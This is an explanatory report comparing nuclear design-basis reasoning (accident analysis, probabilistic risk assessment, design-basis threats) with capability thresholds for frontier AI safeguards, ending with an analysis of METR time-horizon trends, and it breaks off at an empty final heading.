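# Design-basis reasoning and safeguards for advanced AI

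## What a design basis is

A design basis is the stated set of events, conditions or attackers that a safeguard must withstand, together with the criteria for judging whether it has withstood them. The term comes from nuclear engineering. Before a utility builds a reactor, its engineers and the regulator settle which pipe breaks, earthquakes, floods and power failures the plant must survive, and how much damage is acceptable. The boundary of this set is called the envelope. The plant's permanent safety equipment must handle everything inside the envelope, and operators and public authorities plan separately for what lies outside it.

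Developers of advanced AI face a similar choice. They put safeguards around models that might help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, and each safeguard works only for some range of model abilities and against some kind of attacker. Nuclear engineers could rely on physics, test rigs and long records of earthquakes and floods. The record of what AI models can do covers only a few years, and each new model changes it.

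Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, but few concern plant safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear domain and sorts them into four problem areas: the early governance of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The design basis falls under only the last of these.

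### The definition and its origin

The main rulebook of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 50.2 defines design bases as information that identifies "the specific functions to be performed" by a piece of the plant and the values "chosen for controlling parameters as reference bounds for design". An emergency pump's function might be to deliver water to the core after a pipe break, and its values might be a flow rate, a pressure and a starting time. Engineers may take the values from accepted good practice, or derive them by analysing a postulated accident, one assumed for the calculation.

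A design basis, as defined above, is a decision about what to defend against. Somebody chooses the values, and may use a forecast to do so, but the definition does not include probability.

The people who worked under the regulatory definition disagreed about its meaning. According to the NRC's *Proposed Final Regulatory Guide DG-1093*, inspectors found that some plant owners were not maintaining their design-basis information as the rules required. When owners began reconstructing the missing documents, they turned out to disagree about what counted as a design basis. The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), had to write worked examples, which it revised in *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000). Since this happened in an industry with licensed plants and resident inspectors, we should not expect the AI version to be clear-cut.

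The idea predates the definition, going back to the 1950s, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, judged early power reactors against a "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that reviewers thought could happen. The applicant had to show that the containment building and the distance to the nearest town would keep the public's radiation dose within limits. In April 1962, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reactor Site Criteria* made this approach part of federal regulation.

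The word "credible" was a problem because reviewers had very little operating history. They relied on engineering judgement and left out of the analysis any accident they judged incredible. In the later 1960s, as utilities ordered much larger reactors, the Commission's advisers also came to doubt that a containment building would hold a fully melted core. Preventing a melt became more important than containing it, and emergency cooling became central to licensing. The *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which the Commission adopted in 1971, reflect this change. They set out a range of postulated events instead of one worst accident, and the functions that each safety system must perform during those events. Their introduction still includes a warning, in the 2026 text of the Code of Federal Regulations, that their development "is not yet complete". One of the open matters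 it lists is the systematic, simultaneous failure of equipment that designers had duplicated for safety.

### A loss of coolant, step by step

In a water-cooled reactor, the uranium fuel sits in long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called the cladding, and water carries the heat away. Shutting the reactor down stops the chain reaction, but radioactive products in the fuel keep giving off heat, initially at 6 or 7 per cent of full power. If a pipe breaks and the water escapes, the cladding heats up. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat and leaves the metal brittle.

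A design-basis accident is a postulated accident that the plant must survive within fixed limits. The classic example is the loss of coolant, which is governed by the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*. The rule covers every break through which water escapes faster than the normal supply can replace it, up to a "double-ended rupture" of the largest pipe in the cooling system, in which the pipe breaks completely and water pours from both ends. Because the largest break is not necessarily the worst for the fuel, the rule requires analysts to calculate breaks of enough sizes and locations to give assurance that the worst is among them.

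Next the analyst assumes harsher conditions. The emergency cooling must work with power from only the plant's own generators or only the outside grid. In either case it must also work despite one further failure somewhere in the safety equipment, a requirement called the single-failure criterion. For instance, a diesel generator might fail to start and leave a pump without power. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, several failures that result from one occurrence count as a single failure, so the analyst has to trace what else each fault would disable. Lecture slides from a university Department of Nuclear Science and Engineering say the criterion is meant to achieve high reliability "without quantifying it", and add that engineers learn how the system behaves by searching for the worst single failure.

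The inputs are also pessimistic. An analyst who follows the Code of Federal Regulations' *ECCS Evaluation Models* (ECCS stands for emergency core cooling system) assumes the reactor has been running continuously at 1.02 times its licensed power. The extra 2 per cent covers error in the instruments that measure power. In 2000 the NRC revised the requirement to permit a smaller allowance for owners who could demonstrate that their instruments were more accurate. Stating the reason for a conservative assumption provides a basis for relaxing it when that reason weakens, which a bare safety factor does not. The NRC also accepts a realistic calculation in place of the pessimistic one, though at the time of the 2000 revision most analyses still used the pessimistic method.

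Finally the analyst compares the result with limits that do not depend on the plant. Under the Code of Federal Regulations these are:

- The cladding may not exceed 2200 °F (about 1200 °C) at its hottest point.
- Oxidation may nowhere consume more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness.
- The hydrogen may not exceed 1 per cent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
- The core must keep a shape that water can still cool.
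- Cooling must continue for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires it.

A calculated peak of 2190 °F passes and one of 2210 °F fails, regardless of how often such a pipe might break. Engineers call this deterministic safety analysis, a pass-or-fail demonstration, under pessimistic assumptions, that the system survives chosen events. An analyst who takes the realistic route must show a high probability that the true result stays within the limits. That probability concerns errors in the calculation, which still assumes that the accident happens.

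The 2200 °F limit is well below the melting point of the cladding, so a plant that just passes still has some margin, which is the distance between what the design basis requires and the point at which the safeguard fails. The rule dates from 1974, and the text in force in July 2026 still has the same temperature, although the NRC proposed revising the cladding criteria in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014).

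The calculation is less settled than the limit, so the NRC requires a plant owner who finds an error in the model, or changes it, to estimate the effect on the peak temperature. Once the effects add up to more than 50 °F, the owner has 30 days to report them and to propose a schedule for a new analysis or some other remedy. A similar trigger for review is relevant when the analysis covers an AI model that its developer will replace within months.

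### Why regulators also estimate probabilities

The quality of a deterministic analysis is limited by its list of events. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, which the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the NRC, instead estimated how likely many different accidents were and how bad each would be. That approach is now called probabilistic risk assessment.

Its basic tool is the event tree. The analyst starts from an initiating event, such as a pipe break, and splits the story in two at each safety system, according to whether the system works or fails. Every path through the tree is one accident sequence, and its yearly frequency is a product:

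frequency of the sequence = frequency of the initiating event × probability that system A fails, given the event × probability that system B fails, given the event and the failure of A

In a hypothetical plant, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and each of two pumps fails once in 100 demands. If the pumps fail independently, the sequence in which the pipe breaks and both pumps fail has a frequency of one in 10 million per year. If both pumps stand in the same basement and the broken pipe floods it, the second is nearly certain to fail with the first, and the frequency rises about a hundredfold, to one in 100,000 per year. Most of the difficulty is in estimating how likely one pump is to fail given that the other has failed. The plant's core-damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all sequences that damage the core.

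The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at roughly one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It also found that the giant pipe break, on which licensing had concentrated, contributed less to the risk than small breaks and routine disturbances in which several things then went wrong. A review panel rightly criticised the study in 1978 for understating its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened two months later. A relief valve stuck open, causing a small loss of coolant, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. This was the kind of accident that the study had found contributed more to the risk than the giant pipe break.

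The NRC has since built probabilities into its rules without giving up the older method. Its 1986 policy statement on safety goals set quantitative health objectives for the risks of prompt death and of latent cancer death (NRC, 1996). The Code of Federal Regulations requires the holder of a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, to complete a probabilistic assessment before the first loading of fuel and upgrade it every four years. The newest American framework, published in March 2026, uses both methods. Under its *Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, design-basis accidents are used to set design criteria "through deterministic analyses". Other event sequences are grouped by likelihood as "anticipated" (those engineers expect at least once in the life of a plant), "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

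Regulators use both pass-or-fail tests and probabilistic assessments because each makes up for weaknesses in the other. A pass-or-fail test gives designers a number to build to and inspectors something to check, and it doesn't depend on a failure rate that nobody has had time to observe. But it can't show how much safety meeting that number provides, or whether a combination of small faults is more dangerous than the large fault the design must withstand. A probabilistic assessment can show both, but it needs data on failures, and it too leaves out whatever its makers did not imagine. The two methods also inform each other. For example, designers may drop certain violent effects of a pipe rupture, such as a whipping pipe, from the design basis once they have convinced the NRC that the rupture is extremely improbable.

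*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine deterministic and probabilistic requirements. It recommends the same for AI, but its account of AI shows how hard that would be. Developers have no blueprint that explains a trained model's inner workings, which undermines a deterministic demonstration, and there is too little historical data to estimate probabilities well. The nuclear regulator can fall back on one method where the other is weak, but for AI both are weak, at least for now.

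### Exceedance, and Fukushima Daiichi

An exceedance is an event or capability outside the envelope. Nuclear engineers call such an event "beyond-design-basis". Planners may still have prepared for it. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations describes a backup power source for a "station blackout", the loss of all alternating current at a plant, but labels the case a "non-design basis accident". An exceedance does not always cause failure, since margin may absorb it. The dangerous case is the cliff-edge effect, in which a small increase in the hazard makes the outcome much worse.

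It is easy to picture a natural hazard exceeding the design envelope, because the envelope is often a height or a speed. American designers must start with the most severe event in the historical reports for the site and its surroundings, then add margin for the "limited accuracy, quantity, and period of time" of the data. The 2026 framework in the Code of Federal Regulations also refers to hazard frequencies and ties the design-basis level to an assessment of the particular site.

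The design tsunami for Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, changed several times. The figures usually given are 3.1 metres when the government licensed the plant in 1966, based on a wave from the 1960 earthquake in Chile; 5.7 metres after a reassessment in 2002; and 6.1 metres in 2009. In 2008, engineers working for the operator, TEPCO, made a trial calculation for a great earthquake nearer the plant and got heights of up to 15.7 metres, but TEPCO did not adopt that result as its design basis. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed reached about 14 to 15 metres around the first four reactors, where the ground stood at 10 metres. Seawater flooded most of the backup generators and the electrical switchgear, and three reactor cores melted. Regulators in many countries then rewrote their rules for events that exceed the design basis.

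The record behind the 3.1 metres was short, but TEPCO had an estimate close to the real height three years before the wave. It chose to leave that estimate outside the design envelope because it considered the figure too uncertain to design for. The accident also had a cliff edge. Designers had duplicated equipment so that no single fault could disable it, but once the water rose above the ground around the reactors, it disabled most of that equipment together.

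### The corresponding terms in AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) used a stricter definition from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which covered only models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". This report uses the looser definition because, under the stricter one, a model stops being frontier once a better one exists. A model generation is a newly trained or substantially upgraded model that replaces its predecessor and may have different capabilities. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering what users send, restricting who has access, or guarding the model's weights, the file of numbers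 needed to run a copy. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards.

Suppose a developer sets a capability threshold, deciding that it will need stronger protection once a model can guide a person without laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. Its current model fails the developer's tests for this ability, so the developer releases it with refusal training and a simple filter. The next model passes the tests, so before releasing it the developer must add a stricter filter, check the identity of users who want help with biology, and protect the weights against theft.

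In design-basis terms, the threshold marks the edge of an envelope. The first set of safeguards is adequate for models below it, and the new model exceeds that set's design basis. AI developers seldom use these terms, and the parallel is an interpretation of what they do. It is also incomplete. As Touzet and colleagues point out, a capability is a source of risk, and measuring it does not estimate harm, which also depends on who wants to misuse the model and what else stands in their way. A nuclear site handles attackers separately, through a design-basis threat, which describes the adversaries the site must be able to defeat.

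A deeper difference is that an analysis of a loss-of-coolant accident has a known upper limit, set by the fixed diameter of the largest pipe. A smaller break may be worse for the fuel, but the analyst does not have to consider a larger one. There is no comparably clear limit for the next generation of AI models. Ee and colleagues warn that more powerful models may show dangerous capabilities that developers would not have predicted from earlier versions.

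Sea wall designers, who also have no pipe diameter to set an upper bound, rely on a record of past waves and assume that the sea will keep behaving as it did. Statisticians call this assumption stationarity, meaning that the probability distribution of the hazard stays the same over time, so past records describe future risk. AI capabilities plainly break that assumption. Whether this rules out a design basis for AI safeguards depends partly on whether a design basis needs a stationary hazard at all. The loss-of-coolant analysis takes its upper bound from the plant's own pipes and does not use a record of past breaks. It also depends on whether anything about AI could set a similar bound that holds at least until the next model arrives.

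## Three ways to choose what a safeguard must withstand

Nuclear engineers and regulators choose design bases in roughly three ways. They estimate how often a natural hazard reaches a given size, postulate the worst accident the plant itself could credibly produce, or describe an attacker. This grouping is an interpretation, and the methods overlap in practice. But they rest on different assumptions, so a short and changing record may undermine one and not the others.

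### How often the hazard comes

A designer can start from a probability when the hazard is a flood, storm or earthquake. Let p be the chance that the sea rises above a wall in any one year. The return period is 1/p, so a wall with a p of 1/100 holds against anything smaller than the "hundred-year flood". The name refers to the yearly chance, not to a regular interval between floods, so a town can have two such floods in a decade.

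The designer usually cares about the whole life of the structure. A single year passes without an exceedance with probability 1 − p. If p is the same every year, and one year's floods have no influence on the next year's, then n years in a row pass without an exceedance with probability (1 − p)^n. It follows that:

chance of at least one exceedance in n years = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a reactor that runs for 40 years behind a wall built for the ten-thousand-year flood, the chance of a flood exceeding that level is 1 − 0.9999^40, or about 0.4 per cent. For a house at the edge of the hundred-year flood zone, the chance of at least one flood is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 per cent, over 30 years and 63 per cent over a century. A designer can also use the formula to find the flood height that matches an acceptable risk. Accepting a 1 per cent chance of exceedance over 40 years gives an annual probability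 of about 0.00025, or a return period of roughly 4,000 years, and the designer then looks up the corresponding flood height.

Designers assume stationarity both when they estimate p and when they use it in the formula. A century of records has only about a 1 per cent chance of containing a ten-thousand-year flood, so statisticians estimate p by fitting a curve to the recorded floods and extending it far beyond them. This treats every year on record as a draw from the same distribution. The formula then assumes that this distribution will hold for the life of the structure. If p changes from year to year, the designer can use a different value for each year, but has to forecast those values.

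The American practice is to take the worst event in the historical reports and add a margin. This avoids calculating p, but it still assumes that the past is a guide to the future. The first design tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi was based on the same assumption.

### What the plant could do to itself

The loss-of-coolant analysis starts from the plant instead. It can use physical limits such as the size of the largest pipe, the heat the fuel gives off after shutdown, which physicists can calculate, and the mass of zirconium in the core, which limits how much hydrogen can form. An analyst can therefore look for a bounding case, one at least as bad as every other case on the list, without knowing how often such pipes break.

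Deciding what to leave off the list still takes judgement. A rupture of the steel vessel that holds the core could make a bigger hole than a break in any pipe. American regulators left it out of the loss-of-coolant analysis because they considered it incredible, given the quality of the steel and the owners' inspections. The largest pipe is therefore the upper limit only if vessel rupture is excluded, and calling a rupture "incredible" is a rough claim about its frequency, even without a number.

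That claim, though, rests on knowledge of steel, welds and cracks, and it can be true even if future accidents don't come from the same distribution as past ones. It does depend on the plant staying as the analysts described it, so an owner who wants to raise the reactor's power or change its fuel has to check whether the old analysis still holds. By this standard, a new generation of AI model is more like a new plant than a modified one, because training can change the abilities that the earlier analysis relied on.

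### From threat assessment to design-basis threat

Attacks have no return period and no physical upper limit comparable to a reactor's largest pipe, so someone has to decide which attacks a safeguard must withstand. The NRC does not intend its design-basis threats to cover every conceivable attack because, as it explained in *Design Basis Threat*, a final rule published in March 2007, "there is no theoretical limit to what attack scenarios can be conceived".

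The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out a method for doing so in the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a guide from 2021. It has these steps:

1. The state defines what it, its regulator and the plant operators are each responsible for.
2. Analysts identify and assess the threats to nuclear security in the country, including threats to computers.
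3. From their assessment, officials write a design-basis threat, which covers the adversaries' intentions as well as their capabilities, or an alternative that the guide calls a representative threat statement.
4. Regulators use the description to set requirements, and operators use it to design their security.
5. The state keeps both the assessment and the description valid as circumstances change.

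According to the agency's leaflet *Design basis threat helps strengthen physical protection systems*, this effort is worthwhile because sites get effective protection without overdesign and the requirements have a consistent basis across the country.

*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) gives a detailed public account of the American process. It is an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. NRC staff read intelligence reports from around the world and look for "adversary characteristics", such as a weapon, a tactic or a size of bomb. They discard any that the design-basis threat already includes, and any that a foreign military would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each of the rest, they consider what kind of group has used it, whether that was in a stable country or in a civil war, how often this has happened, how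 easily others could obtain the means, and whether the target had guards comparable to a nuclear plant's. The staff then make a recommendation, and the NRC's commissioners decide by majority vote.

The resulting attacker appears in section 73.1 of the federal rules, in force in July 2026 as eCFR's *Purpose and scope* (the eCFR is the electronic edition of the Code of Federal Regulations). For sabotage of a reactor, plants must be ready for:

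- well-trained, dedicated people, with military skills, who are "willing to kill or be killed" and know which equipment to attack;
- help from an insider, who may only pass on information or may disable alarms and join the violence;
- hand-held automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents;
- vehicles on land and water, for transport or as bombs, with the bombing possibly timed to coincide with an assault;
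- a cyber attack, which the rule names without further description.

The rule doesn't specify the number of attackers or the size of a bomb. The NRC keeps these details in restricted documents, which it can update without rewriting the rule as long as the changes stay within the rule's wording. When the NRC proposed an adversary force able to operate "as one or more teams", commenters objected that a plant could read this as permission to prepare for only one team. The NRC disagreed, but the current rule lists the modes separately (a single group, multiple groups, groups combined with individuals, and separate individuals) and requires plants to prepare for each.

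Each plant then writes a security plan, and the NRC tests it with mock attacks (force-on-force inspections). A professional team tries to reach a "target set", the smallest group of equipment whose loss would cause a release of radiation. The team may use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design-basis threat, so the test has a defined pass mark. GAO reported that the NRC had inspected 20 of 65 sites against the new threat by November 2005, and that guards at one exercise may have learned about the scenario beforehand.

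### Where the operator's duty ends

A private company cannot defend its plant against an army. The NRC's rule on this, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), does not require licence applicants to include design features specifically to protect against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The rule dates from a time when officials feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida.

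After 2001, the NRC did not use the exemption to cover al-Qaeda, though those last words look broad enough. It relied instead on the limit of what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against. The NRC said explicitly that the two limits are not equivalent. The exemption concerns attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. The design-basis threat describes capabilities, whoever has them, so an attacker may exceed it without being an enemy of the state. What guards can reasonably be expected to defend against can also change, for instance if Congress lets them carry better weapons.

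An attack from the air is the clearest case of this division. In roughly 820 of the 919 comments on the proposed rule, commenters asked the NRC to consider barriers such as "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables that would surround a reactor and stop an airliner. The NRC refused. It reasoned that active defence against aircraft needs military weapons, which are the responsibility of the Department of Defense, and it pointed to reinforced cockpit doors and other improvements in aviation security. It left air attacks out of the design-basis threat but ordered plant operators to prepare for the fires and explosions that a crash might cause.

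Several commenters wanted a clear line between the operator's duties and the government's. The NRC answered that such a line was neither possible nor desirable, because in a real attack guards, police and federal forces would all respond with whatever they had. That answer is sensible for an emergency, but it is little help to someone deciding in advance how much protection to pay for.

### Revisions after 2001

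The NRC has had a design-basis threat since the late 1970s. It added a truck bomb after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant site, both in 1993. In April 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it issued orders that increased the number of attackers, widened the list of weapons and enlarged the bomb. Plant owners had until 29 October 2004 to put the new security in place. The industry estimated that it had spent over $1.2 billion on security since the 2001 attacks.

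In 2005 Congress told the NRC to define the design basis threat in a formal rule and to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks, several coordinated teams and threats from the air. The proposed changes included a wider range of vehicles, a more flexible description of the insider, and a vehicle bomb coordinated with an assault (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The NRC added cyber attacks to the final rule after a member of the public asked it to.

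The Department of Energy, which oversees America's nuclear weapons sites, sets its own design-basis threat. It issued a new one in May 2003 and made it more demanding in October 2004. For sites where the danger was sabotage, the Department and the NRC used similar intelligence on the size of terrorist cells and vehicle bombs. GAO nevertheless found that the NRC's requirements were generally less rigorous, and the Department included attackers' weapons that the NRC left out. The Department set a still stricter threat for sites that hold nuclear weapons, where a theft would have far worse consequences. The two agencies chose different design-basis threats from much the same evidence, which shows how much the choice depends on what risk an agency will accept.

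GAO called the NRC's procedure "generally logical and well defined", but it also traced what happened between the staff's draft of January 2003 and the final version. The industry's trade body, NEI, had objected to three elements:

| Element | NEI's objection | Staff's final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Unlikely at that size, police would probably detect it, and some sites lacked the land to keep it at a distance | Reduced to the size NEI proposed | Accepted the reduced size |
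| Weapons | Too expensive to defend against, and typical of an enemy state | Removed several, but kept one that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s | Removed that one and one other |
| Violent insider | No cost-effective defence | Kept | Kept, but let plants reduce the likelihood through screening and monitoring of employees |

The staff explained that terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft. NRC officials told GAO that the changes came from further analysis of intelligence and of what was reasonable, not from the industry's objections. GAO did not conclude that the officials were wrong, but it objected that the same staff had assessed the threat and collected the industry's comments at the same time, which made it appear that feasibility had shaped the threat assessment. It also found that the commissioners had no written criteria for what a private force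 could reasonably defend against. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a stronger claim than GAO in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, where she said the audit detailed "inappropriate influence" by the industry.

The NRC agreed to keep intelligence analysis separate from industry comments at the start of future revisions. It did not accept the need for detailed criteria, and in 2007 it repeated that they would be "unduly restrictive". It also acknowledged that it cannot legally consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate, and denied having done so in the rule. But in 2003 it had asked the industry how much it would cost to defend against particular characteristics. Those figures may not have influenced the outcome, but outsiders cannot check without written criteria.

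### Attackers who adapt

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that it is "unjustified in general" to treat attacks like accidental failures such as pipe breaks, with a frequency for each and a probability that the defences fail. Terrorists look for information and research several options before they choose one, and a probability that analysts assign beforehand does not capture that.

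A hypothetical site has ten gates, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being unguarded on any night. An attacker who picks a gate at random gets in 10 per cent of the time. An attacker who watches all ten gates first gets in whenever at least one is unguarded, which happens on 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, of nights. (This is the return-period formula with gates in place of years.) An analyst who assumes that each gate is equally likely to be attacked, whatever its condition, will report 10 per cent and greatly underestimate the risk from the second attacker.

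The risk analyst Barry Ezell replied that the paper repackaged limitations he and his colleagues had already identified. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that he had refuted none of their technical points. They also rejected the obvious fix of having intelligence analysts allow for what terrorists know. If the attacker can distinguish situations that look identical to the analysts, they argued, the analysts may have no well-defined probability to assign to the attacker's choice. That seems right as a criticism of fixed probabilities, but it is a weaker objection to calculation in general, since an analyst who knows that attackers will watch the gates can work out the 65 per cent.

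A design-basis threat avoids much of the problem by assuming that the attack takes place and that the attackers already know what to hit. But the NRC still relies partly on past frequency when it decides what the threat includes. The staff excluded some weapons and the larger bomb partly because terrorists had rarely used them, and they derived the number of attackers from a statistical study of hundreds of past attacks. How to count attackers was also open to dispute. Commenters wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number on 11 September, but one official report had described that day as four separate hijackings and another as a single act by four teams. Past frequency is also weak evidence of what attackers will do if they choose their method after studying the defences. The NRC compensates by considering tactics that potential attackers have only discussed or trained for, and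 by reviewing the threat regularly.

AI could make the past rarity of attacks even weaker evidence that they will stay rare. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports on meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts that the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) held in July and October 2025. Participants were most concerned that frontier models could piece together information from public documents. Licence applications, environmental studies and court records contain more about nuclear plants than most attackers could work through unaided. A model might use these documents to infer a plant's layout, find gaps in the plant's safety analysis, or fill in redacted text. Some experts doubted how much of this was new, because software could already sift large amounts of data.

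Case Lackner and Kara conclude that "a static, checklist approach to nuclear security" cannot respond effectively to capabilities that change so fast. They do not mention the design-basis threat, and a threat description that officials review twice a year is hardly static. Their warning applies better to the plans and equipment that operators build around one version of it. They also argue that the burden will fall disproportionately on the nuclear side, because developers cannot foresee every misuse and attackers can remove the safeguards from models whose weights are public. The argument is reasonable, but its conclusion suits the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body that funded the meetings.

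The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), the industry body's own account of the same workshops, describes AI as something that might accelerate existing threats but would mostly not create new ones. If that is correct, a model that tells attackers which equipment to destroy would make more groups capable of an attack that the design-basis threat already covers, since the attacker in section 73.1 is assumed to have this knowledge. An estimate of attack frequency would have to change at once. A plant that can defeat the described attacker would not need a redesign, although it may have to prove this ability more often. In cyber attacks, however, AI might raise the attacker's skill beyond what officials assumed when they wrote the restricted details.

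### What replaces a stable distribution

Only the frequency method needs a stationary distribution. The credible-accident method needs a physical limit, enough understanding of the machine to find the bounding case, and a machine that does not change after the analysis. If an AI developer could show that a model lacks the means to cause some harm, however capable it is, the same reasoning would apply, at least until the developer gave the model new means.

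Choosing an adversary is the closest match to how AI developers set security levels against different classes of attacker, because it requires neither a constant hazard nor a physical limit. It requires current intelligence about what attackers can do, an authority that can settle where the operator's duty ends, and somebody willing to take responsibility beyond that point. The description of the adversary must also be revised faster than the threat changes. The NRC took 19 months after September 2001 to issue its new design-basis threat, and plants had another 18 months to comply, though the NRC ordered other security measures in the meantime. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times in three years, so a revision at that pace would describe attackers equipped with obsolete models.

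## The objection that AI's record is short and keeps changing

A record supports a forecast only if the process that produced it continues, and AI developers keep replacing the models they test. A new generation may come with more computing power, different training data, a new training method and new tools, any of which can change its abilities. On this view, even waiting would not help, since ten more years of test results would mostly describe retired models.

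The objection has support from safety engineering. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that safety cases in aviation and nuclear power rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. Once engineers have validated the system, the argument largely holds until the next design change. But AI developers discover a model's capabilities after training, and a company that builds on another firm's model may not know when the supplier changes it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the standard methods for rating cyber risk, which suit human attackers with relatively stable characteristics and cannot represent capabilities that change quickly.

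The objection applies to two records. One is the record of what models can do, which developers could extrapolate to set an envelope. This record is detailed but hard to interpret. The other is a record of service without serious failure, which developers could cite as evidence that their safeguards work, but it is very short.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known record of AI ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR researchers, among them Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), proposed a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled human would take. They estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a frontier model, at about 50 minutes, and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since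 2019.

METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks it relies on estimates or on times from its own quality checks.
2. It runs the AI model six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating.
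3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

The curve is logistic, which means that it has this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × (ln h − ln t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half.

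A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do whatever a person does in two hours. METR's tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the human times come from people new to the project. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people who set the times are a small and biased sample. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that models do worse on messier ones. The doubling time would still be right if this inflated every horizon by the same factor, but not if the gap between test tasks and real work is growing.

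The 50 per cent line also matters for safeguards. A user who wants a dependable assistant needs to know which tasks a model almost always completes, but METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more tasks to measure one. For an attacker who can keep trying, even occasional success matters. Suppose a model has a four-hour horizon and its odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. It then succeeds on one attempt in nine at a 32-hour task. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 69 per cent of the time.

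Real attempts at the same task are not independent. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying would have helped only with the last group. Even so, a developer who wants to put an upper bound on what attackers can do should place the edge of the envelope beyond the 50 per cent horizon.

### One series, several doubling times

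In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised version of the measurements, Time Horizon 1.1, and calculated the doubling time for three periods:

| Models released | Original task set | Revised task set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with original estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means growth of about 3.6 times a year, and one of 89 days means about 17 times a year. If progress sped up in 2024, the long window averages a slow period with a fast one, so its rate is too low for forecasting. If progress did not speed up, the apparent change in the short window is noise. The short window also contains fewer models, and the whole revised set has only 14, of which 11 were the best of their time.

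The revision changed METR's estimates for models it had already measured. METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73 and removing 15. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Most of the new estimates lie within the old margins of error, but a developer who had planned around a doubling time of 109 days in December would have had to change that to 89 in February, even though no new model had appeared.

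Later data have not settled which window is right. The writer Dror Poleg, using METR's results file up to April 2026, lists doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days for the period since 2023.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Under METR's revised measurements, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had a horizon of 5 or 6 minutes. Some of the fast growth since 2024 may therefore come from models passing through this easier range, in which case the 89-day figure would exaggerate how quickly they will progress on harder tasks.

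### Where the measurements run out

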